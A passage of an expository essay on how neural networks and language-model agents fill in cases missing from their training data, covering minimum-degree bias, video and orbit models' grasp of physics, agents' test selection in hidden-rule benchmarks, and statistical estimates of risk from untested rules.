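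They also trained several networks on three functions of 15 bits. On all three, a random features model and an encoder-only Transformer (a version of the design behind most language models in which every position can draw on every other) learned something very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. An ordinary network with four hidden layers and a two-layer network with differently scaled weights learned blends of that interpolator and the true function. The bias toward the minimum-degree interpolator was still present in these blends but weaker, and high learning rates could weaken it further.

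One of the three functions tests whether a network carries a pattern over from cases it has seen. It arranges the 15 bits in a ring, multiplies together each run of three neighbours and adds up the fifteen products. Abbe and colleagues removed every string whose first three bits were all −1 from the training data. The remaining strings included examples in which each of the other runs was all −1, and the function treats every run the same way. The Transformer nevertheless learned something close to a function that keeps the other fourteen products but replaces the product of the first three bits with a lower-degree substitute. When those bits are all −1, the substitute gives 7 instead of −1. A person would probably have guessed that the fifteenth run works like the other fourteen. A training penalty that favours symmetry can counteract the bias, but someone has to know about the symmetry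 to add it.

The bias also helps to explain why networks often fail on problems longer than those they trained on. One example is learning the product of all 15 bits, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd, from strings with at most six −1s. The number of −1s serves as the string's length here. Some function of degree 6 fits all such strings, but Abbe and colleagues prove that its average squared error over the full set of strings is above 3,003², or about nine million. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1. Their four-layer network did not learn exactly this function, but the lower the limit on −1s in training, the less weight it gave to the full product.

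### Networks that fill the gap differently

Most language models use causal attention, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues gave their Transformer causal attention, removed its position encoding, and trained it to multiply the first two of 16 bits. With the first bit fixed at 1 in training, the true product made up 55% of what the network learned. With the second bit fixed instead, the figure was −2%, and the network's output hardly depended on the fixed bit. Restoring the position encoding reduced the 55% to 17%.

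In another experiment, a Transformer got cases missing from its training data right. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained one to report whether all of 20 bits were 1. Half the training strings were all 1s, and the rest had a single 0 among the first fifteen bits, so the last five bits were always 1. In the test, any 0 was among those last five. The Transformer scored 100%. A minimum-degree interpolator ignores bits that never vary in training, so it would have answered yes to every test string and been wrong on about half of them.

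Zhou and colleagues explain this with a different measure of simplicity, the length of a program in a small language called RASP-L, whose operations correspond to steps that a Transformer can easily perform. A one-line program can search the whole input for a 0, and ignoring the last five bits would complicate it. They conjecture that Transformers tend to learn the shortest such program that fits the data, and they note that the result does not hold for simpler networks without attention. The conjecture also fits some successes on longer problems. Transformers trained on counting sequences of up to 60 numbers could count sequences of up to 150 almost perfectly. For addition with the digits in the usual order, the network failed on long carries until the training data included many of them.

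Abbe and colleagues reply that the 20-bit task is a boundary case, because every bit affects the answer. They also trained a Transformer on a product of four bits, one of which was held fixed. It almost recovered the true product when the strings contained only those four bits, but moved quickly towards the minimum-degree fit as they added irrelevant bits. This makes their reply plausible, although the evidence comes from a different function.

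The way the data represent a problem matters too. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a Transformer to multiply two numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, when at least one of them was always 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The network instead settled close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. On these inputs, however, the formula is just the smaller of the two numbers. The rule looks complicated as a polynomial and simple in words.

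| Task | Missing from training | What the Transformer learned | Its answer in a missing case | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two bits (Abbe and colleagues) | Both bits −1 | Close to x₁ + x₂ − 1 | About −3 for −1 and −1 | 1 |
| Multiply two numbers from −1, 0 and 1 (Pushkin and colleagues) | Neither number 1 | Close to the smaller of the two | About −1 for −1 and −1 | 1 |
| Are all 20 bits 1? (Zhou and colleagues) | A 0 in the last five places | A rule that covers all 20 bits | No | No |

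Pushkin and colleagues also found exceptions among random features models, and some depended on the network's nonlinearity. They prove that these models regain the preference for low degrees if the data encode each value as one of several equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. Bits written as 1 and −1 are the simplest case of this encoding, so the tidy results for bits may be unusual.

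No choice of network avoids the problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, consider training data that leave out whole dimensions of the problem, such as the later digits of a long sum. They prove that any two guesses that fit the data do equally well when averaged over every function that fits the data. A network therefore succeeds only if its inductive bias happens to suit the world. Chen and colleagues stress, though, that having few examples is very different from having none. A network trained only on three-digit sums may learn to ignore every later digit, but a handful of five-digit sums rules that out.

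### Films of simple shapes

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a two-dimensional simulator in which simple shapes move and collide under the laws of classical mechanics, such as inertia and the conservation of energy. The simulator could produce unlimited training videos and exact answers to compare with a model's predictions. The researchers trained video generators to continue a scene from its opening frames, and made both the models and the datasets larger to test the effect of scale.

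The models predicted new videos essentially perfectly when these came from the same range as the training data. Scaling up measurably improved predictions for videos that combined familiar elements in new ways. The models failed on videos outside the training range, and Kang and colleagues conclude that scale alone is not enough for a video model to discover fundamental laws. The improvement on new combinations fits the idea that a model can predict an unfamiliar scene using mechanisms learned from familiar ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to a speed that was absent from all the training videos.

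Further tests suggested that the models were imitating the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. A model that works this way can do very well where it has many similar examples. But if it has seen only slow and fast objects, it may make a medium-speed object accelerate or slow down to match one of them.

Which training example counted as "closest" depended most on colour, then on size, velocity and finally shape. If the training data contained only red balls and blue squares, this order would make a blue ball behave like the blue squares, although colour has no effect on how anything moves. Because colour and shape always go together in such data, it could not have shown that matching by colour was wrong.

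### Orbits without a law of gravity

A network can also see a wide range of situations and still lack a rule that connects them. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be using geometry, but Isaac Newton's law of gravity also made it possible to calculate other things, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits could make the same step from orbits to the law of gravity.

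Researchers trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

To find out what law the network was using, they trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems of two bodies and applied *symbolic regression*, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law is

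F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. From five samples of the network's predictions they obtained five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which the distance has no effect at all. They conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb and not a single law.

For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor that averages the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on its output recovered Newton's law in all five samples. This shows that symbolic regression can find the law, but the comparison is uneven because the network had to work everything out from positions. A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so those positions carry almost no information about the planet's mass, which is part of the formula.

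Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. They included two true force values from each test system, which fix the effect of the masses and leave only the distance to account for. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do depend on both. This time the formula was

F ∝ m₁/eʳ,

which at least makes the force weaker with distance, though in the wrong way. Missing information about mass is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

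Researchers took a network that predicts the next move in the board game Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions were often wrong, but they frequently had the same legal moves as the real board. A network that only has to predict legal moves can treat two positions with the same legal moves as one. Similarly, predicting orbits may require some summary of the motion without requiring force as a separate quantity.

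Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an orbit of 450 points with the force values filled in for ten of them. The models were not told that the numbers were forces, and most of their predictions for the other points were poor. All three models date from 2025, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. A network's design can also matter. In 2023 a group led by Pablo Lemos recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

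### A lamp in an earthquake

More recent video models are better at predicting motion they have rarely seen. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six pretrained models to predict how a hanging lamp swings during an earthquake. The models received an opening frame, the movement of the ceiling and two lengths describing the lamp. They were trained on 5,206 simulated videos, and the training objective included no laws of physics. Before this training, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

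All six learned that the lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's natural frequency. Five also kept it on the arc that a rigid rod allows. The hardest test concerned the period T, the time for one full swing, which grows with the angle θ₀ (in radians) from which the lamp starts:

T(θ₀) = Tₙ(1 + θ₀²/16 + …),

where Tₙ is the period of a very small swing. A lamp released at 60° takes 7.1% longer per swing than one released at 10°. The training data hardly showed this effect, which made up 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, and only 1% of two-second stretches went beyond 45°. Yet Wan, Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos and Kandinsky all reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a true swing. The sixth model, SANA, did so only at 45° and not at 60°.

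To check whether the models had copied the period from those two seconds, Li and colleagues substituted a clip of an artificial pendulum whose period does not depend on the angle. In the models' continuations, the period still lengthened by nearly the same amount as before. This is strong evidence that they had learned the rule, but the rule was rare in training rather than absent, so by Chen and colleagues' distinction this was a case of few examples.

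Another test did go outside the training range. The lamps in the training videos had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and Li and colleagues tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that copied the closest example would make these lamps swing as if they had one of the training lengths, an error of 14–17%. The lamps generated by Wan, Hunyuan and Helios always swung as if their lengths were outside the training range, on the correct side. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%.

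Pretraining seems to have made the difference. Li and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on the same earthquake videos, and on cases similar to the training videos their error was about half of Wan's. But they extrapolated correctly in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, and when the scene contained three hanging objects, they merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained models kept the objects separate. Pretraining may also explain why these results look so different from those of Kang and colleagues. The large amount of ordinary video used in pretraining probably included many swinging objects, so a lamp length that is new in the earthquake videos may not be entirely new to the model.

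The adapted models still had unhelpful defaults. When Li and colleagues moved the ceiling mount 750 millimetres from the centre, four of the six drew the lamp too close to the middle, by medians of 75 to 288 millimetres. When they released a lamp at 60° and supplied only one frame, Hunyuan and Helios left it hanging there in all forty trials. Only Wan swung it with a correctly lengthened period, and only in three of four sets of runs. Hunyuan and Helios did swing the lamp correctly after two seconds of video, so they had learned how pendulums move, which the single-frame test alone would not have shown. They failed to infer from one picture that the lamp was about to fall.

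Li and colleagues also trained one version of Wan on a block that rocks on a shaking floor. The model did well at predicting when the block would lift off, but when the block struck the floor, its speed dropped by only 31% of the correct amount. They suggest that a swing provides evidence of its rule in every cycle, while an impact is over almost at once.

### Forty physics tests

These models had extra training on the kind of scene they were tested on. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tested eight video generators without further training. They gave each model an opening picture and a written description for 40 simple experiments, then measured quantities such as angles, periods and water levels in the 1,280 resulting videos. Each video is scored out of 100 points. Fifteen are for coherence and showing the required events, which another AI model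 judges. The other 85 are for physics, and a video gets none of them if its coherence score is below 80 out of 100.

| Experiment | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan2.2 | CogVideoX1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Charged spheres repelling each other | 98.3 | 97.2 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Pendulum with a wide swing | 57.8 | 79.9 | 53.8 | 48.4 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 18.0 |
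| Water level as floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with a stone in the ice | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 40 | 57.8 | 54.9 | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two models with the highest averages, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, both came out in 2026. They score far higher than CogVideoX1.5, and on some experiments they are nearly perfect while most other models score close to zero. The measurements seem sound, since simulated videos with correct physics averaged 97.5 on physics.

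In the two experiments with ice, the water level stays the same when plain floating ice melts but falls if the ice contains a stone, because the stone displaces less water on the bottom than it did while the ice held it up. A model that never changes the water level would be right in the common case of plain ice and wrong in the unusual case of ice with a stone. Seedance may do this, but its scores alone cannot confirm it.

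The eight models' low average score on free fall, 26.6, needs a different explanation. Every free-fall video passed the coherence check, but the objects did not fall with the right acceleration. Falling objects must be among the most common events in any large collection of videos, so the models probably had plenty of examples and still did not learn the rule accurately. More of the same footage might not help much.

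HunyuanVideo-1.5, the model that Li and colleagues adapted, scored 73.5 on the benchmark's wide-swinging pendulum when it started from a picture and a written description. They report that their training made most of the model's moving videos still. The original model may therefore have been better than the adapted one at starting a swing, which may bear on why the lamp stayed motionless. The two tests differ in other ways too, however.

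### When nobody knows which cases are missing

Abbe and colleagues chose which strings to leave out and knew the right answer for each of them. Gao and colleagues knew how water and pendulums behave, so they could find errors in the eight models' output. They did not control what the models had trained on, so they could not tell whether an error came from missing data. Someone who relies on a model in ordinary use often knows neither what its training data left out nor what the right answer is. *World Models*, a survey from 2026, treats it as unsettled whether a system can learn an environment's true dynamics from recorded video alone or has to act on the environment. It does grant that current video models capture regularities that go along with physical behaviour, such as that objects fall and liquids flow.

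A developer could rehearse by removing some well-understood cases from the training data and seeing how the network fills them in. This should have worked for the ring of 15 bits, because an encoder-only Transformer treats all positions alike. Removing any other triple would have produced the same kind of error and warned the developer about the one that was really missing. With causal attention and no position encoding, the rehearsal could have misled the developer. In the two-bit experiment, fixing the second bit would have suggested that the network ignores whatever stays constant, but when the first bit was fixed, more than half of what the network learned was the true product.

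## Experiments comparing passive observation with chosen tests

A learner that can act may be able to produce a missing case itself instead of waiting for it to turn up. This helps only if it chooses actions whose results would differ depending on which candidate rule is true, reads the results correctly, and revises its beliefs when the results contradict them. Several recent studies test how well agents do this when a language model chooses their actions.

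### Finding the rules of a software project

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, used a simulated software project. Its state consists of four numbers: features waiting, features shipped, bugs, and technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that cause trouble later. At each step the team ships a feature, fixes bugs or tidies the code to pay off debt. Shipping increases the debt and also adds

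⌊debt / k⌋

bugs, where k is a fixed number and the brackets mean rounding down.

Accuracy on ordinary runs was a poor guide to whether a learner had found these rules. One simple program looked up the most similar of 10,000 recorded steps, all from random actions. It reproduced all eight runs exactly but was right on only 30% of a set of cases that together triggered every part of the rules.

The researchers also gave three small language models records of random actions and asked them to write the rules as a program. These programs got 33% to 43% of the same cases right, and the largest model did worst. A model given a description of the rules in words got every case right. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that the records lacked the necessary information, so a more capable model would not have helped. But even the best-fitting program reproduced only about 90% of the records, so poor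 fitting may have caused some of the errors.

Their next experiment avoided this difficulty by giving the learner a complete list of 108 candidate sets of rules, which differed in k and in how much each action changed the debt and the bugs. After every action, the learner crossed out each candidate that had mispredicted the next state. The researchers repeated this for five different hidden rules.

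One learner observed passively, which here meant acting at random, and another chose the action that would best split the remaining candidate rules. The second learner identified the rule in 11.2 steps on average, compared with 14.7 for the random learner. The random learner never identified two of the five rules before its budget ran out. These failures are more informative than the 3.5-step gap, because the paper doesn't report the size of the budget or how the failures count towards the random learner's average.

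The two rules it missed had a large k. Whether k is 6 or 8, for example, shipping adds no bugs until the debt reaches 6, so observations below that level can't distinguish the two values. A learner that acts at random keeps reducing its debt, so the debt rarely gets that high. More random steps mostly repeat earlier observations, just as more spaced rows did. Random variation was enough for the engineer with the tank because that system was linear.

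While the debt is low, no single action can separate k = 6 from k = 8, so looking one step ahead gives no reason to prefer any action. The researchers had programmed the learner that chose its actions to ship whenever actions tied, which built up the debt. Another learner, which already knew the true rule and always eliminated as many candidates as it could in one step, took slightly longer, at 11.6 steps. Sometimes the best action reveals nothing yet but makes a revealing test possible later, and here the researchers supplied that idea through the tie-breaking rule.

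This experiment was small, with one simulated world and five hidden rules, and the people who ran it also built the software framework it was meant to demonstrate. The mechanism is simple enough that I expect it to work elsewhere, though the numbers may differ.

### Puzzles with hidden rules

A short hand-written procedure chose the tests in the software project, and the candidates were already listed. Language-model agents usually have to come up with the candidates as well as choose the tests.

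*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid, and after a wrong attempt the game highlights the cells where the path broke a rule. Each game has 20 levels, and the first few are small and introduce the rules. On 17 private games, Anthropic's Fable-5 solved the most levels, but only 24%. Opus-5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro were within one percentage point of it. A run ends at the first level the model fails, so the other 76% includes many levels that Fable-5 never reached.

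To find out how much of the difficulty lay in discovering the rules, the researchers stated the rules in the prompt for eight other games. Opus-5's score, which compares its number of actions with a human player's, rose from 59.9 to 97.8, and it solved every level they tested. General advice of the same length raised the score only to 63.6, so most of Opus-5's difficulty lay in finding the rules. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, improved only from 8.0 to 10.1 when given the rules, so it could hardly use them.

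These scores also depend on the software around the model, so the 24% is not the limit of what such models can do. Opus-5's score on the private games rose from 30.6 to 68.1 with a system that let it write and run code. Some of its programs found the right path by submitting several to the game. When Ning and colleagues excluded levels on which a program had tried three or more paths in one turn, the score was still 55.3.

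### Failing to look

An agent may miss a rule because it never produces the evidence for it. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) measures how informative agents' chosen tests are. The player sees pictures of scenes made of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids, and tries to work out a hidden rule, such as "an odd number of pieces". The player starts with one scene that satisfies the rule and one that doesn't, then designs new scenes, predicts whether each one satisfies the rule and learns the answer. After a correct prediction, the player can guess the rule, and is shown a counterexample if the guess is wrong. The game ends after about 30 scenes.

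Three kinds of agent, using four models, played 28 games. Their win rates ranged from 7.9% to 35.7%. People who played six of the games won 73.3% of the time.

To measure how informative a scene was, the researchers took up to 20 of the most probable rules that still fitted the evidence. If p is the total probability of the rules that the scene would satisfy, its expected information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

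This is 1 if the rules divide evenly, 0.47 if they divide nine to one, and 0 if they all agree. The table shows results with the model GPT-5.6 Terra in every row except the last two, which describe programs with a purpose-built vision system and the game's own language for rules. The researchers measured information in games where the agents received exact descriptions of the scenes instead of pictures.

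| Player | Games won from pictures | Games won from descriptions | Average information per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that simply answers prompts | 33.6% | 58.6% | Below 0.2 bits |
| Model that weighs a set of hypotheses | 27.1% | 22.9% | Below 0.2 bits |
| Model combined with program search | 35.7% | 54.3% | 0.245 bits |
| Purpose-built program, random scenes | – | – | 0.392 bits |
| Purpose-built program, chosen scenes | 92.1% | 96.4% | 0.542 bits |

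All three agents chose less informative scenes than a program that generated scenes at random. The agent that weighs hypotheses was designed to pick the most informative of ten scenes, but 26% of the scenes it proposed exactly repeated earlier ones.

The rules of the game may explain part of this result. An agent earns a guess only by predicting correctly, and the scenes that are easiest to predict are the least informative. The measure also covers only rules in the game's language, so a scene can get a low score if the agent is using it to test some other idea.

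People predicted only 53.9% of their scenes correctly but still found most of the rules. This may be a sign of good testing, because if a test divides the candidate rules evenly, nobody can predict its result better than chance. The agent with the best predictions got 80.7% of its scenes right but won only 15.7% of its games.

Running more tests does not necessarily improve a model's choices. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models batches of cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. For each case, the model chose one of four responses, ordered from weakest to strongest, and a hidden rule determined which was best. Between batches, the model could invent as many test cases as it liked and see how well each response would have worked. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest with 67.3, followed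 by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried the most test cases, 113 on average compared with Gemini's 88, but scored only 52.9.

Forcing the agents to test more raised the average number of different test cases from 33.9 to 53.8, but their scores fell by 2.0 points on average. Scores rose by 9.4 points when the earlier batches were left in view, which gave agents more evidence without their having to seek it. Wang and colleagues infer that the agents chose uninformative tests. They did not directly measure how informative the tests were, but their inference is consistent with the results from ZendoWorld.

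An agent with a goal may also have little reason to look around. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents complete tasks in 30 text-based worlds of rooms, boxes, locks and keys, then asked them a total of 1,967 questions about those worlds. This benchmark, Task2Quiz, is older than the others, and its results come from older models. GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of the tasks but answered only 50.2% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was highest on questions about where things were (62.5%) and lowest on questions about properties that only an action reveals, such as whether a box is locked (35.9%).

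Liu and colleagues mainly blame a lack of exploration, but their scoring already allows for that, because the correct answer for an agent that never met the evidence is that it cannot tell. Failing to try the box therefore doesn't lower the score by itself. An agent loses marks when it forgets or misunderstands what it saw, or claims to know something it never tested.

Some agents stop testing even when they have just written that more than one answer is still possible. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models on tasks such as finding an object by lifting one cup at a time. Before each action, the model wrote its own list of the answers that were still possible. When the evidence was insufficient and this list still had several entries, the models answered anyway between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model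 and task.

The researchers then trained the models with rewards for continuing while the evidence left several answers open. This cut the rate of premature answers to between 0.1% and 2.2% and raised accuracy by 17.1 percentage points on average. The models learned to gather evidence for longer but not to choose more informative actions, as each action still added only about as much evidence as before.

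### Misreading the results

A well-chosen test doesn't help if the agent misreads its result. In ZendoWorld, exact descriptions of the pieces raised the win rate of the agent that simply answers prompts by 25 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Terra. With Gemma 4, they raised the win rate of the agent that uses program search from 10.7% to 56.4%. These agents had been missing rules partly because they did not see the pieces correctly. The agent that weighs hypotheses improved with only one of the four models, so its main weakness was not perception.

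Models differ greatly in how well they handle raw pixels. In the path puzzles, Ning and colleagues normally gave the models a text diagram of the board. When they supplied the raw pixel grid instead, Kimi-K3's score fell from 24.6 to 8.7 and that of Anthropic's Opus-4.8 fell from 22.8 to about 11. The score of Opus-4.8's successor, Opus-5, hardly changed, from 30.6 to 30.3. Opus-5 still gained a lot when the researchers stated the rules, so better vision did not remove the need to discover them.

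### Failing to revise

An agent can also keep its hypothesis after seeing evidence against it. AdaExploreBench tests this by changing the hidden rule partway through without telling the agent. One factor stops mattering, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third reverses. The earlier observations cannot reveal the new rule, so the agent has to notice that its choices are working less well and start testing again.

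Six of the eight models scored clearly above chance before the change, and their scores dropped by an average of 26.9 points immediately after it. By the end, their scores were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes that the researchers could compare, the agent described the rule exactly the same way before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 65.6%.

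Most agents rarely repeated an old test to see whether its result had changed. Agents that repeated tests more often were generally better at recognising what was new, although this is only a correlation. Agents were more likely to notice that a new factor mattered than to notice that a familiar one had reversed its effect.

In ZendoWorld, people's guesses agreed with about 90% of the scenes they had already seen. For two of the three kinds of agent, the figure stayed below 80% for most of the game. Many of these agents' guesses therefore could not have been right, because they contradicted scenes the agents had already seen.

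Sometimes the evidence needed to revise a conclusion is no longer available. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied 56 small worlds with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and kept the full record. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, where the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

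On the worlds where the chain lost most, writing each note from the full record recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the two stronger of the three models that Liu examined most closely. The limit on note length was therefore not the main cause. An agent with only its predecessor's note and its own round could not go back to an earlier observation that had seemed unimportant at the time.

### Differences that nobody thinks to test

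In most of these worlds, a test is easy to run and the agent can undo its effects or start again. Even some games are exceptions. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses a survival game with zombies in which the agent has only one life. A player that acts at random dies too soon to meet many of the game's mechanisms, so the researchers had a language model explore, told to discover as many mechanisms as possible. Outside games, some tests could do irreversible harm.

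The hidden rules in these experiments are also few and short. The researchers wrote them and often told the agents what kind of rule to expect. In AdaExploreBench the agent knows the four families of rules in advance, and in the software project the true rule is always among the 108 candidates. ZendoWorld includes one rule that its purpose-built program cannot express, and the program never found it.

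A learner that chooses tests only to separate the candidates on its list has no reason to test for anything else. Suppose it lists all 256 tables for the row of cells and starts with the row 00010111000. This row contains all eight three-cell patterns, so a single step eliminates every table but one. If every cell keeps its state, the learner settles on Rule 204 and stops. But the world may also have a rule that the middle cell of five adjacent live cells dies. None of the 256 tables includes that rule, and the test could not reveal it because the row has no five adjacent live cells. A random row of 100 cells would have contained five adjacent live cells about four times out of five.

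## Putting numbers on confidence in an untested rule

Five adjacent live cells turn up in about four random rows out of five, so in a world of random rows, a rule about five live cells will often come into play. But that doesn't tell us whether a learner has the rule right. It is easy to confuse these two questions, because a long record without accidents seems to answer both. Let f be the probability that an untested rule comes into play at a given step, and w the probability that the learned version of it is wrong. If a wrong version always gives the wrong result, the probability of a mistake at that step is

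f × w.

We can estimate f by counting past observations, as long as the future resembles the past. We can't estimate w this way, because those observations include no outcomes of the rule.

### Estimating how often a rule will matter

If a rule has probability f of coming into play in each trial, the probability that it never does in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once f exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound of 3/n the *rule of three*. With 3,000 such trials, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have never had a particular complication and might conclude that they never will.

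The upper bound can be much higher than the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior based on that experience, the upper bound is 0.11% and the average estimate is 0.022%. Priors that are supposed to assume nothing give upper bounds anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which one is used.

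Using the upper bound to be cautious can also lead one to underestimate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had correctly given about 13,000 negative results and no positive ones. Taking the rule of three's upper bound as the false positive rate gives a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues instead used the average of their posterior and got 5.3%. The upper bound gives a lower probability of illness because it assumes that false positives are more common.

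The rule of three also requires independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. The spaced cells do not meet this condition because every later row is a copy of the first.

The rule of three concerns a single event chosen in advance. A learner may also want to know how likely the next observation is to be of any kind it has never seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for this, now called the Good–Turing estimate:

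N₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 10,000 observations include 40 kinds of transition seen exactly once, the estimate is 0.4%. To see why, pick any observation in the record and imagine that it had come last. It would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the record, and that is true of 40 observations out of 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% for any one missing kind, but there may be many missing kinds, and their probabilities add up.

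The estimate depends on how one sorts observations into kinds. If every frame of a video counts as its own kind, each kind occurs once and the estimate is 100%. Sorting 10,000 groups of three cells from long spaced rows by pattern gives only four kinds, each seen many times, so the estimate is zero. This is correct while the rows stay spaced, but the estimate would still be zero if the next row had two live cells touching.

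### When a planner chooses what happens next

Both methods assume that future observations come from the same source as past ones, but a system that starts to plan can change the source. Suppose a new planner looks for actions with good predicted results and spends 30% of its steps in new situations. In 1,000 steps it meets about 300 new situations, instead of the 4 expected from the Good–Turing estimate of 0.4%. That estimate may have been accurate for the behaviour that produced the record.

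Running the system for longer helps with f but not with w. Suppose 300 of the planner's 1,000 steps are in new situations, all governed by a single untested rule, and the learned version of that rule has a 20% chance of being wrong. The planner will make either no mistakes or about 300, depending on whether it has the rule right. The expected number is 300 × 0.2 = 60, which is not close to either outcome. Using several copies of the same planner does not spread the risk, because they would all be right or all be wrong.

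### The catch-all

A Bayesian learner can calculate w from its posterior, but only if its list of candidates includes the true rules. To allow for rules it hasn't listed, it can reserve some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call the *catch-all* hypothesis. Stanford's New Induction is one argument for reserving a lot. But the learner can't update the reserved probability in the usual way.

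Suppose a learner divides 99% of its prior equally among the 256 tables for the row of cells and reserves 1% for a catch-all that covers anything else, such as rules that depend on five cells. The spaced cells eliminate all but sixteen tables, which together keep 0.99 × 16/256, or about 0.062, before rescaling. To update the catch-all, the learner must multiply 0.01 by the probability of the record under the catch-all, and the result depends heavily on that probability.

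| Probability of the record if the catch-all is true | Posterior probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 1/16 | 1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.02% |

A listed table makes definite predictions, so we can calculate how well it fits the observations. The catch-all covers every unlisted rule, and its prediction is an average over all of them with weights that nobody has specified. Choosing weights would amount to adding those rules to the list with their own prior, and the catch-all would then cover whatever was still missing.

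The same problem affects predictions about cases nobody has observed. Suppose the catch-all has a posterior of 14%. Some of the unlisted rules that fit the record make 110 live and others make it dead, and additional spaced rows eliminate neither group. If the listed tables are split evenly, the overall probability that 110 gives live could be anywhere from 43% to 57%. If they make live 99.99% certain, it could be anywhere from 86% to almost 100%. The catch-all can change the prediction more when the listed tables are closer to certain.

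The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested avoiding the catch-all by comparing only theories that people have proposed. This works for choosing between two tables, because the ratio of their probabilities doesn't depend on the catch-all. But someone who has to rely on the better table can't learn from the ratio how likely that table is to be right.

Observations can sometimes show that the list is incomplete, because every table on it makes a wrong prediction. They can't show this for an unexercised rule until the rule applies.

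### Allowing for an error in the model

Risk analysts face the same problem when a model gives a disaster a very low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a model puts the disaster at one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the disaster has a 1% chance of happening. The total is

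10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the model's own figure. In their own example, Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand instead of 1% for the last chance, and get just over one in a million.

Almost all of the total comes from the second term, so lowering the model's figure hardly changes the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking about the danger of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If we replace one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰, the total is still about one in 100,000.

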